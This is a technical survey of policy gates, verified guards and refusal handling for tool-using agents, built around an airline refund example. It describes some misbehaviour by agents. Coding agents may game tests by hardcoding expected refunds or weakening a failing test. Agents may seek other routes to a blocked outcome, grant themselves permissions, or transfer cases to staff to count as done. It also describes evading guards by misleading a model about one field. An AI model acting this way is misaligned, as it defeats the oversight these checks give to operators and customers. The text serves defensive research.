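A judge can misread the facts, or misapply the policy to facts it has read correctly. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) removes the second kind of error by limiting the model to filling in a form. Code completes the fields it can determine, such as whether the current task permits the tool. A language model completes the fields that require understanding text, choosing each value from a fixed list. For example, it records whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted source. Other fields combine these values with "and", "or" and "not". A program then applies the policy to the finished form and allows or refuses the call.

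Because the number of possible forms is finite, Zhang and colleagues can check the policy before they deploy it. They use Z3 to search for a form $r$ and a verdict $v$ that the policy produces but that break a safety requirement $A$:

$$\exists\, r, v : \ \text{Policy}(r, v) \land \lnot A(r, v)$$

If the solver finds a counterexample, the policy has a gap and needs revision. If none exists, the policy meets the requirement for every possible form. The solver finishes before the agent starts serving a customer, so it adds no delay to the service.

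Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, and at most 0.7% succeeded on AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, the agent completed 60.0% of the normal AgentDyn tasks, down from 76.7% without protection. The policies did not transfer well to new work. With a policy developed on AgentDojo, the AgentDyn agent completed only 10.0% of its tasks. An airline that adds a new tool or service would probably have to develop the policy further before the agent could use it.

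The proof covers the form but doesn't show that the model filled it in correctly. Suppose a customer uploads a document containing someone else's account number, and the model records that the number came from the customer. Even with a perfect policy, the program will send the money to the wrong account. An attacker can therefore get around the policy by misleading the model about one field. Ordinary mistakes also add up. If a verdict depends on five extracted facts and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently, all five are right only about 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report successful attacks and completed tasks, but their main results don't show how often the model filled in a field incorrectly.

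The best remedy is to have the model extract fewer facts. One check in *interwhen* (2026) compares a refund's destination with the original source of payment. The destination comes from the tool call, but the model finds the payment source in the record of the conversation. If the order database holds the payment source, code can read it there, and the check no longer depends on the model to find it. *NOMOS* (2026) goes further by accepting facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims. It decides within microseconds because it doesn't call a language model. A customer can still lie in a message, so an amount or a date should come from a tool result.

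Where extraction is unavoidable, the system can track how uncertain each extracted fact is. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) attaches a probability to each basic fact and carries it through Datalog rules like those in FORGE. The airline could then refer a refund request to a person for review when the probability of a violation is too high.

### Checks on finished work

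An agent can produce a bad result even when every call it makes is acceptable. A coding agent might edit twenty files, with nothing wrong in any single edit, and leave a program that no longer starts. Software teams already guard against this by keeping the main version of the code on a protected branch, which accepts a change only after certain checks have passed. A continuous integration (CI) server, separate from the agent, runs these checks by building the changed program on a clean machine and testing it. The agent can still experiment freely on its own branch.

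Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to control a coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor. The agent could not send its changes to the shared repository until one tool had scanned the code for faults and another had scanned it for exposed passwords. Both scans had to cover the latest edits, so the agent couldn't scan a harmless version and then send a different one.

Checks on finished work can also catch something the agent failed to do. An interceptor runs only when the agent proposes a call, so it can't catch a refund that the agent forgets after cancelling a booking. JevAct includes such a check for a telecom company's support agent. Before the agent transfers the customer, the decision model looks for troubleshooting steps that the agent hasn't tried. With JevAct, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.7% of the telecom tasks in all three runs, compared with 39.5% without it.

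The gain disappeared in a test where a different model played the customer. In a replay of 609 transfers, the check flagged 319 of the 533 fixes that were still needed, but also 193 of the 245 that weren't. JevAct limits the damage by letting the transfer through after one objection.

A check on the result can only block a bad result if the result can be held until the check finishes. Code can stay on a separate branch while the tests run, even if they take an hour, but a refund needs either a check before the payment or a holding period.

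Tests also create a new shortcut, because an agent can pass them without fixing the code. Suppose the airline asks a coding agent to repair the function that calculates refunds, and the tests check for refunds of $120, $75 and $0 on three sample bookings. The agent could write code that recognises those bookings and returns the expected amounts, or it could weaken a test that keeps failing. Either way, the tests pass on the CI server, but other customers can still get the wrong refund. An agent that optimises for finishing its task has a reason to do this whenever the real repair is harder.

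The airline can make gaming the tests harder than fixing the code. It should keep the tests and the CI settings where the agent can't change them, or require a person to approve any change to them. It can also test general properties on thousands of random bookings, such as that a refund never exceeds the price paid. The agent can't memorise those bookings, but a function that always returns zero would pass this test, so the suite also needs cases with exact expected refunds. Hiding some of these cases from the agent helps, provided the failure message doesn't print the expected amount.

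## Turning a written policy into executable checks

Companies write their policies for people, but a gate can enforce only what a program can evaluate, so somebody has to translate the policies into code. A mistake in translating a rule affects every decision the gate makes under that rule.

### Sorting the rules

The first step is to identify which rules a program can check. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz et al., 2025) quotes the cancellation policy from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The first four rules in this table paraphrase that policy, and the fifth is invented.

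| Rule | What decides it | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. | Booking time and flight status | Records |
| A customer may always cancel a business ticket. | Fare class | Records |
| Otherwise, a customer may cancel only with insurance that covers the reason. | Insurance status and the customer's reason | Records and conversation |
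| The customer must explicitly confirm before the agent cancels. | The customer's messages | Conversation |
| The agent should be generous with customers in distress. | An opinion about this customer | Judgement |

The first three rules become a single predicate:

```
def may_cancel(booking, reason, now):
    return (now - booking.created <= 24 hours
            or booking.cancelled_by_airline
            or booking.cabin == "business"
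            or (booking.insured and reason in COVERED_REASONS))
```

Writing even this short function requires decisions that the policy leaves open. For example, the function allows a cancellation exactly 24 hours after booking, and somebody has to decide what `cancelled_by_airline` means when the airline has cancelled one of two flights. The person responsible for the policy should make these decisions, not the programmer.

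The records are enough for a business ticket or a booking less than a day old. The customer's reason matters only for an insured economy ticket after the first day, and it comes from the conversation. Letting the model fill in the reason has the same weakness as letting it choose a refund's reason code. Searching the customer's messages for keywords keeps the model out of the decision but misses other wordings. *PolicyGuard* points out this problem in FORGE's published airline policy. For example, a list containing "yes" and "I confirm" would miss a customer who confirms by writing "sure, get rid of it".

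A better solution is to record the fact on the server. Besides a confirmation button, the airline's app could offer a list of reasons and store the customer's choice. The customer can still lie, so the airline may also want a document such as a doctor's note.

The rule about generosity has to stay in the prompt or be applied by a model judge or a member of staff. A program can still limit the cost of a bad judgement, for instance by capping goodwill payments at $50 per booking.

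*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined policies from three benchmarks and concluded that simple checks can enforce many of their security and safety requirements. Typical checks validate a tool call's arguments or insert a fixed confirmation step. The researchers used their own judgment to decide which requirements were enforceable, so another team might classify them differently. They note that developers can remove an enforced rule from the prompt, although keeping it may help the agent choose the right action the first time.

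### From an instruction file to a set of checks

ContextCov (Sharma, 2026) automates this translation for coding agents. It starts from an instruction file such as AGENTS.md and works in six steps.

1. **Parse the file with its headings.** "Use pytest" might appear under "Testing", which is itself under "Backend". The rule then applies only to backend tests, so the parser stores the headings along with the sentence.
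2. **Rewrite each rule to stand alone.** A language model combines the sentence with its headings, giving something like "For backend testing, use pytest."
3. **Route the rule to one of four kinds of check.** A model decides whether the rule concerns commands, code patterns, the structure of the project or a design principle.
4. **Generate the check.** Claude Code writes a Python program for the rule, tries it on the repository and revises it if it seems to raise false alarms. For design principles, it writes instructions for a model judge instead.
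5. **Let developers review the result.** A file stores each check next to the original sentence, and developers can edit the check or switch it off.
6. **Enforce it.** The checks run while the agent works, and any violation goes back to the agent with an explanation.

Sharma illustrates the four kinds with the instruction file of VS Code.

| Kind | Example | Method | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Never run `npm run compile`. | Inspect the command before it runs | Block |
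| Source | Leave out unnecessary parentheses around a function's parameter. | Search the parsed code | Report the file and line |
| Architecture, decided by code | Put files in the right layer of the project. | Examine file locations and imports | Report the file |
| Architecture, decided by a model | Don't use another component's storage keys. | Have a language model read the change | Warn |

To intercept a command such as `npm`, ContextCov places a small program with the same name in a folder that the shell searches first. When the agent calls `npm`, this substitute runs the checks and starts the real program if they pass. Otherwise, it prints the broken rule and exits with an error.

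Each rule also has an identifier computed from its headings and text. If a developer edits one section of the file, ContextCov regenerates only that section's checks and leaves the others as the developers reviewed them.

### The ContextCov experiment

Sharma tested ContextCov on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from 12 Python projects. The issues are older than AGENTS.md files, so a language model wrote an instruction file for each project from its contributor guides, linter settings and automated test configuration. ContextCov turned these files into 788 checks.

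Running the checks on the projects' existing code produced 5,435 alerts. Human reviewers judged 82.8% of a random sample of 384 alerts to be correct. This precision figure doesn't account for rules that the extraction missed.

An agent running on GPT-5.2 then attempted every issue in three setups, always with the instruction file in its prompt. In the first, it got no feedback. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed each patch (a proposed code change) against the file. In the third, ContextCov's checks provided the feedback. The last two setups allowed up to five rounds of feedback.

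| Measure | Prompt alone | Model as critic | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final patches free of violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Issues resolved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average feedback time per issue | None | 133.7 s | 27.7 s |
| Average total time per issue | 327.9 s | 461.4 s | 422.4 s |

The compliance figures favour ContextCov because the evaluation scored every agent with ContextCov's own checks. Its agent had up to five chances to satisfy those checks, while the other agents never saw their output. A mistaken check would therefore count against the baselines, but ContextCov's agent could change its code to satisfy it. The result is good evidence that an agent can fix the problems a check reports, but weaker evidence that ContextCov's patches followed the instructions better.

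The critic's 50.3% is also doubtful. Sharma suggests that the agent did worse with the critic than with no feedback because the critic's comments led it astray. But the paper gives the same figures, 151 clean patches out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations, for the critic's own verdict on those patches. Two different graders are unlikely to agree so precisely. The 50.3% may be the critic's score entered in the wrong place, in which case it isn't comparable with the other two.

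The share of resolved issues is more trustworthy because SWE-bench's own tests determine it. With ContextCov, the agent resolved 22 issues that it missed with the prompt alone, and missed 9 that it had resolved without ContextCov. The difference is statistically significant on its own ($p = 0.031$), but Sharma didn't correct for making three such comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The checks at least don't seem to have made the agent worse at resolving issues.

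The translation may also have been easier than usual because the instruction files were generated. Much of their content came from linter settings and test configurations, which programs already enforce. Developers' own files are vaguer, and most of the instructions Voria and colleagues collected from such files could not be checked from the finished work.

### Guards built from a company's policy

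Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM Research compile company policies into checks attached to individual tools. For each tool, a language model lists the rules that apply, quotes the policy sentences behind them and invents requests that comply with or break each rule. The model sets aside rules that a program can't check before the tool call and explains why. A human reviewer can then see which policy sentences no tool covers, which is useful because it is much easier to correct a wrong rule on a list than to notice a missing one.

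GPT-4o found 77% of the policy references that the researchers had matched to the tools by hand, and 88% of the references it chose were right. Adding irrelevant rules to the document lowered a score combining the two measures by 9% to 18%.

A model then turns the example requests into tests and writes the guard code, revising it until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. The researchers graded the guards with 61 tests they wrote themselves. The guards GPT-4.1 wrote passed an average of 82% of each tool's tests when people had matched the rules to the tools, and 75% when GPT-4o had done so. The guards failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones, because errors in the generated code stopped the guards before they could approve a request.

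The guards still helped a live agent. On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%. The share of tasks that the agent got right in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Repeating the policy to the model before every action raised this share only to 27.3%. The guards' errors on permitted requests would tend to cause false blocks, but the test reveals little about these because every task involved a forbidden request.

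Zwerdling and colleagues' method is now available in Langflow, a tool for building agents. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that generates guards from plain-language rules and saves the code for later runs.

Splitting a policy into small rules for each tool can also let violations through. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy, as when several small refunds together exceed a yearly limit.

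### What a proof covers

Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a mathematical proof. A language model reads a rule in ordinary language and writes two things: a policy function in Python, and a formal specification of what the function must do. The system lists any ambiguities and asks the user about them, or picks the most plausible reading if there is no user to ask. It tests the function and then passes it to Nagini, a program verifier, which tries to prove a statement of this form:

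$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p \;\{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

The verifier tries to prove that if condition $C_{\text{pre}}$ holds before the function $p$ runs, condition $C_{\text{post}}$ holds when it finishes. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible input. If the proof fails, the model uses the verifier's error report to revise the function or the specification.

For the airline, $C_{\text{post}}$ might require that any refund the function allows is no larger than the limit. Nagini could prove this for every booking and amount. But a function that refuses every refund also meets that specification, so the specification must also state when the function has to allow a refund. And if the policy sets the limit after deducting a fee but the specification leaves out the fee, the proof will still succeed and the agent will overpay.

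The proof therefore shows only that the code meets the specification, which may not match what the airline meant. A language model writes both from the same request, so one misunderstanding can easily end up in both. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the specification by hand.

VeriGuard stopped every attack with all four models on Agent Security Bench, which tests agents with several kinds of attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks under attack, compared with 42.1% without a defence. A language model applying the same rules directly also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks.

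Formal verification seems to have contributed little to this result. When Miculicich and colleagues added the stages one at a time, generating the policy cut the average attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and the following stages brought it to zero before formal verification was added. Verification may still catch rare errors, but it could not lower the attack success rate any further on this benchmark.

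*AutoCedar* gives an idea of how much harder it is to capture a policy's intent than to meet a formal target. Its system wrote a Cedar policy that met the formal target in all 221 benchmark tasks. In a separate test of intent, its policies were equivalent to the reference policies in 89.0% of 200 cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policies directly.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean 4, a language for programs and mathematical proofs. Five Qwen models executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. This perfect enforcement follows from the design, because the policy that blocks the calls also defines which ones count as forbidden.

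### Rules that compile and still misfire

A generated rule can be valid code and still make the agent's job impossible. The compiler in *NOMOS* uses a language model to extract rules and an ordinary program to check whether each rule can work. One retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the user first. The model turned this into a ban on all tools before authentication, including the two lookup tools that authenticate the user, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

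Such defects were common. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for retail. In a separate test without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. The program could find these faults just by comparing each rule with the list of tools, their arguments and the conditions each tool can satisfy, without needing a proof.

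A reversed rule is harder to catch. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check. The researchers found the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs. Any company that keeps logs can do the same with almost no effort before enabling a new rule.

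With ten compiled rules in place, the share of the airline agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, as measured by a separate set of 16 hand-written rules. But both sets wrongly blocked cabin changes on basic-economy flights, which the policy allows even though it forbids modifying the flights themselves. Comparing the two sets could not reveal this shared mistake, but having a language model review the refused calls against the full policy did. A model judge is useful for this kind of review even where code makes the live decisions.

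### How strictly to read an unclear rule

Some rules have more than one reasonable reading. Suppose an instruction file contains the rule "Use pnpm". Pnpm is one of several programs for installing JavaScript packages. The rule's author may have wanted to rule out only npm, the most common alternative, or may have meant the rule for a single folder. ContextCov applies the strict reading and blocks npm, yarn and bun throughout the project, so an agent can't install packages in a folder that still relies on npm.

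Sharma defends this choice with the same argument used for fail-safe defaults, that people notice a false block but not a violation that slips through. The developer can fix a false block by making the sentence more precise or adding an exception, so strict checks also push authors to write clearer instructions over time. The argument is convincing when a developer regularly reviews what the checks have blocked.

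However, many agents work unattended, so there may be nobody to lift a false block. Sharma suggests that the agent could propose a correction to the instruction file. A person would have to approve it, because the easiest correction for a blocked agent is to weaken the rule. In customer service, a false block also harms someone who has no say in how the policy is worded, such as an airline passenger who is owed a refund.

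Reading a policy strictly can create rules that nobody wrote. VS Code's instruction file describes four subfolders of the `workbench` folder. ContextCov's example check treats this description as a complete list, so it rejects files anywhere else in `workbench`. But in the same example, the code that needs a new file is in a fifth subfolder, `workbench/common`.

How a policy is interpreted can also change how compliant an agent appears. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking, but it is debatable whether one "yes" can cover several changes announced together. *NOMOS* found that 66.3% of the unguarded agent's changes broke the policy if every change needed its own confirmation, compared with 36.8% if one confirmation could cover the whole list.

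It is best to settle such questions before the gate goes live. The developer can show the policy's owner a few borderline requests, such as a cancellation exactly 24 hours after booking, one "yes" for three changes or a cabin upgrade on a basic-economy ticket, and ask what should happen in each. The developer can then turn the answers into tests, so that they still apply when someone regenerates the code. Where a case remains unsettled, the strict reading makes sense for a payment the airline can't recover, provided the agent can pass the customer to a member of staff. A warning is probably enough for a choice of package manager, which a developer can easily reverse.

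## What agents do after a refusal

When a gate refuses a call, the customer is still waiting for an answer. The agent may correct the call, turn the customer down, repeat the same call or give up. The choice depends on the model and on the gate's message, which is often the agent's only clue about what to do instead.

### Three replies to one refund

Take the earlier request for a $1,200 refund when the policy allows $120. The gate could return any of these messages:

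| Type of message | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare error | "Refund failed." |
| Reason | "The policy allows at most $120 on this booking." |
| Reason and permitted alternative | "The policy allows at most $120 on this booking. Tell the customer. If they accept $120, call `refund` with that amount. If they dispute the limit, call `transfer_to_staff`." |

Repeating the call is a sensible response to a bare error, because a network fault could produce the same one. The reason shows that repeating the call is pointless, and in this case it also suggests the correction. Many reasons don't suggest a correction. If the message is "This refund has no approval", the agent can't tell whether to run an eligibility check, ask the customer something or refuse the request.

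The best alternative to suggest in a refusal message depends on the rule. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,702 calls that their guard refused in customer-service tasks. Some calls broke several rules. The table shows their counts for the main problems and a next step that a message could suggest for each.

| Problem with the call | Refused calls | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent called a tool it doesn't have, usually one on the customer's own phone. | 551 | Guide the customer through the step. |
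| The agent had skipped an earlier step, such as authenticating the customer. | 411 | Do that step first. |
| The customer had not confirmed the change. | 338 | Ask the customer. |
| The policy forbids the action in any case. | 313 | Decline and offer what the policy allows. |
| The record belongs to someone else. | 268 | Decline. |

The first count covers all invalid calls, nearly all of which were of this type. In the first three rows, the agent can often still do what the customer wants. In the last two, following the rule means refusing the customer's request, so a message that only encourages the agent to try again would be misleading.

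### The airline experiment

Reddy and colleagues built four gates that return a reason with each refusal. The first blocks cancellations that the fare rules forbid, the second checks baggage charges, the third stops the agent from changing the number of passengers, and the fourth blocks changes to any record the agent hasn't read. Reddy and colleagues ran the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench with and without these gates, using GPT-4.1 to simulate the customer.

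| Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The replication makes it unlikely that gpt-4o-mini's gain was luck. GPT-5.2's result is less certain, because Reddy and colleagues did not repeat it and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

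Agents succeed more often when a gate blocks some of their actions, because a refusal leaves the records intact while the agent can still do something else. τ²-bench grades the final database, so one forbidden cancellation usually ruins the run. With gpt-4o-mini, 78% of the observed failures were silent wrong states.

Some of the gain may not require the agent to recover. If the customer asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids, the final record should usually be unchanged. Blocking the call leaves it unchanged even if the agent handles the rest of the conversation badly.

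Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks in which a gate refused at least one call, where success rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5.0 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 14.2, so the gates may have had no effect there. Even with the gates, two-thirds of the runs on the 26 tasks failed.

Results also became more consistent. The share of tasks that gpt-4o-mini completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. A gate catches the same violation every time, whereas the model might avoid it only in some runs.

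Developers will probably see a different gain elsewhere, because it depends heavily on what customers ask for. On eight tasks selected because they were rich in this type of violation, the gain was 30 points instead of 12.4. Reddy and colleagues also developed and tested the gates on the same tasks, and their replication reused those tasks with new seeds.

### Where the gates failed

Reddy and colleagues checked each refusal against the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a refusal as correct if the solution also avoided the blocked change. The audit included a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets, which was not in the main experiment.

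| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. An agent can't recover properly from a false block, because its original call was the right one. A clear message may make things worse. If the gate gets the free allowance wrong and returns an instruction to charge for a bag, an agent that follows the instruction will overcharge the customer.

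Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain, because it was the only gate whose removal lowered success. That is plausible given the gate's precision, but the removal test is weak evidence for it. Removing the gate lowered success by only 2 points, compared with an overall gain of 12. Removing the passenger gate raised success by 4 points, even though that gate never made a wrong refusal, so these differences are probably mostly noise.

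Even a correct refusal can leave an agent stuck. In task 39, the same gate repeatedly refused gpt-4o-mini's calls, and the model failed all five runs. GPT-5.2 did worse with gates than without them on three tasks in which gates refused calls. Reddy and colleagues chose the gates using gpt-4o-mini, and they suggest that gates tuned on one model may block another too often.

They also tested gates in two settings where they expected no benefit. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce much of the policy, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that made one gate keep refusing calls after the agent had corrected them, even though the tool would have accepted them. The second setting was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models call tools correctly over several turns.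 Bad calls in BFCL generally return errors already. A gate that checked the form of each call never refused anything in 200 tasks, and success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it.

The experiment did not compare the gates with a prompt that states the same rules forcefully. Such a prompt might prevent some of the violations that don't involve a lying customer. The experiment also did not compare refusals that give a reason with generic ones, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from blocking the calls and how much from the explanations.

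### What a better message adds

Sankar and colleagues later made the second comparison with five Qwen models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. In one condition, a refusal stated only that the call had not run. In another, it named the broken rule and added a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

| Agent | No guard | Bare refusal | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
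| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All five | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The hint helped the four smaller models, but the largest did worse with it. Each task ran once per condition, so the average gain of two points could be chance. The evidence that the hint changed what agents did next is clearer. They repeated blocked calls less often and recovered from 48 blocked actions, up from 34 without the hint. Both numbers are small compared with the 1,702 refusals, though many of the refused actions had no permitted version.

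Unlike Reddy and colleagues' gates, this guard did not raise success overall. The retail tools already enforce rules themselves, which left the guard less room to improve success, and two of the guard's rules are stricter than the benchmark's.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested how much it helps when an error message names the next step. They made a tool call fail partway through a BFCL task, then continued the task from that point several times, each with a different error message. The agents ran on five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how often the agents recovered from three kinds of failure.

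| Message | Missing permission | Expired login | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 0% | 61% | 59% |
| Reason only | 0% | 82% | 5% |
| Reason and a general next step | 28% | 84% | 6% |
| Reason and the tool to call | 53% | 84% | 88% |

These were technical errors rather than policy refusals, but a missing permission is quite similar to a missing approval. The agents could have fixed the errors by logging in again, but they never did so until a message prompted them to. Naming the login tool worked nearly twice as well as "Please re-authorize to continue."

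A reason can also discourage an agent from continuing. With the rate limit, an immediate retry would have worked, and many agents tried one after the bare error. When told that they had reached a limit, nearly all of them stopped. An agent should stop if the policy forbids a refund, but not if the refund only needs the customer's confirmation, so the refusal should make clear which applies.

When the agent's own call contained a visible mistake, such as a number in the wrong format, the message changed the recovery rate by at most four points compared with the bare error. An excessive refund is different because the call shows the amount but not the limit.

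A refusal that names a step the agent can't take is worse than one that names no step. When the login had expired, one message told the agents to run a terminal command, which they had no way to do. The average recovery rate was 45% with this message, compared with 82% when the message gave only the reason. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 75% to 6%, and it usually left the repair to the user even though it had a login tool. An airline could easily make this mistake, because it wrote its policy for staff. A refusal that tells the agent to "check with the duty manager" is useless unless the agent has a tool for reaching one.

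The gate can sometimes work out the alternative itself. Sankar and colleagues built a search for a permitted call close to the refused one, which also proves that the policy allows it. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100, the search can reduce a request for 70 units to 40. It found a permitted version for 88 of 252 calls that the guard had refused because of their arguments, in a median of 2 milliseconds. They tested it on recorded refusals, not with live agents. For a refund, the gate should offer the reduced amount as a suggestion, since the customer may not want $120 as a full settlement.

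Explanations also help when the threat is an attack rather than a mistake. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to spot unsafe tool calls and compared two ways of using it with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo. The agent completed 20.8% of its tasks when the system ended a task at the first sign of an attack, and 42.8% when the agent received feedback and could carry on. The attack success rate was about 1% either way.

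In a second test, Mou and colleagues varied the feedback given to an older Qwen model facing planted instructions. When the feedback was only a safety rating, 26.0% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 52.5% of its tasks, compared with 7.0% and 58.1% when it included a full explanation. They add the feedback to the agent's context and acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to take it into account. If a gate refused the call outright, the wording of the feedback would matter less for safety and would mainly affect whether the agent finishes its task.

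*PolicyGuard* compares two kinds of refusal on the airline tasks. Its judge returns a message with the missing step or the next question to ask, while Zwerdling and colleagues' code guards return a fixed error. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed in all four runs.

| Agent | No guard | Code guards | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
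| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

With the code guards, Sonnet 4.6 refused every forbidden request, but its completion rate on the 26 tasks that required a change to the records fell from 50.0% to 19.2%. The guards' fixed error messages led to blind retries and made conversations on these tasks four to six turns longer across the three agents, compared with two to four for PolicyGuard.

The better messages are only part of the explanation, because PolicyGuard's judge also refused just 37% to 58% of attempted changes, compared with 71% to 79% for the code guards. The judge's advantage was also much smaller in other domains, at about one point over no guard in both retail and telecom.

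Asking the agent to think again helped less than a judge's verdict. In a test with GPT 5.4, the framework returned each proposed change to the agent with the same policy and checklist but no independent verdict. The rate of success in all four runs rose from 46% to 50%, compared with 58% with the judge. Feedback from code can also help. Coding agents resolved slightly more issues with ContextCov's explanations than with the prompt alone.

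### Loops and retry limits

Repeating a refused refund achieves nothing unless something has changed in between, such as the customer confirming the amount.

Most models seem to stop retrying when they can't fix a failure, but not all do. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested six models on failures they couldn't fix. When a note about the failure replaced the failed call in the conversation history, one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, called the same tool until it ran out of turns in 55 of 60 episodes. Adding "Do not call any tool again" made no difference. The model stopped in 41 of 60 episodes when two of its failed attempts were left in the history, and in 58 when there were three.

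Llama-3.1-8B is a small and fairly old model, and the other five didn't loop like this. The result is still a reason to keep refused calls in the history, even though deleting them would save space. It also shows that developers can't rely on better wording to end a loop, so the framework needs its own limit.

Suppose an agent finds the compliant step after any one refusal with probability $r$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds within $k$ refusals is

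$$P(k) = 1 - (1 - r)^k$$

With an invented value of $r = 0.6$, two refusals give an 84% chance and three give 94%, so a fourth would add little. For an agent like the one in task 39, $r$ is close to zero and extra attempts only waste the customer's time. A limit of two or three seems reasonable for most rules. In simplified code:

```
def after_refusal(session, booking_id, rule, message):
    key = (booking_id, rule)
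    session.refusals[key] += 1
    if session.refusals[key] < 3:
        return message
    session.lock("refund", booking_id)
    return ("A member of staff must decide this request. "
            "Tell the customer and call transfer_to_staff.")
```

The counter tracks refusals for each combination of booking and rule, so a slightly different request for the same forbidden refund still counts. If the agent fixes one problem and is then refused under another rule, a new count starts because the agent is making progress. Once the agent reaches the limit, the refund tool stays locked for that booking. JevAct, the system from *Think Before You Act*, instead runs the third version of a call unchecked.

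Agents sometimes look for another way to reach a blocked outcome, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. A refusal should therefore state whether the policy forbids only the attempted call or the outcome. For example, "The customer is not entitled to any refund on this booking" is clearer than "This refund is not allowed."

Developers can also tell the agent in advance how to respond to refusals. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, offers several modes, including one where the agent asks the user for the missing permission and one where it skips the action. In the least strict mode, the agent adds the permission itself, which *AC4A* describes as not secure at all. The system prompt sets the mode, so an agent may not follow it reliably. The counter above doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

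### Handing over to a person

A handover is useful when the agent can't find a permitted step or when the rule itself may be wrong for the case, but it can also happen too early. In a case from *NOMOS*, a customer confirmed a flight booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without going back to the customer, and the gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent then told the customer that an automated policy gate had blocked the booking and transferred the conversation to a member of staff, naming the rule.

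The gate's strictness was justified, since a retried booking may differ from what the customer approved. But the agent could have solved the problem by asking the customer to confirm again. A refusal message suggesting this might have prevented the transfer.

A separate governance model, also titled *Think Before You Act*, lists three situations in which an agent should stop and involve a person: a rule prohibits the action outright, the action is irreversible, or the agent is unsure whether the policy allows it. Following this list literally would send too many cases to an airline's staff. The agent can refuse a plainly forbidden cancellation itself, and a $20 refund that passes every check hardly needs human review. The third situation also depends on the agent recognizing that it is unsure, which it may not do if it has misread the policy. A limit on refusals and a threshold on the amount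 are easier to enforce.

The staff member needs enough information to decide without starting again. The governance model's handover message describes the intended action, the rule that stopped it and the agent's reasoning. The airline should add the booking record and the amount the policy allows, taken directly from the database, because the agent's account may repeat the mistake that led to the refusal.

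An approved action should pass the gate again before it runs. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a control system that works this way. It suspends an action until a person responds or a time limit expires. The policy must specify which rules a staff member may override, or the gate will refuse the approved action again.

An agent that optimises for finishing tasks also has a reason to transfer every difficult request to staff if a transfer always ends the task and counts as success. The airline should keep the transfer tool available but review how often the agent uses it and which refusals come before it. If a rule sends many customers to staff and staff then approve most of their requests, the rule is probably blocking things that the policy allows.

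## Which actions the checks see

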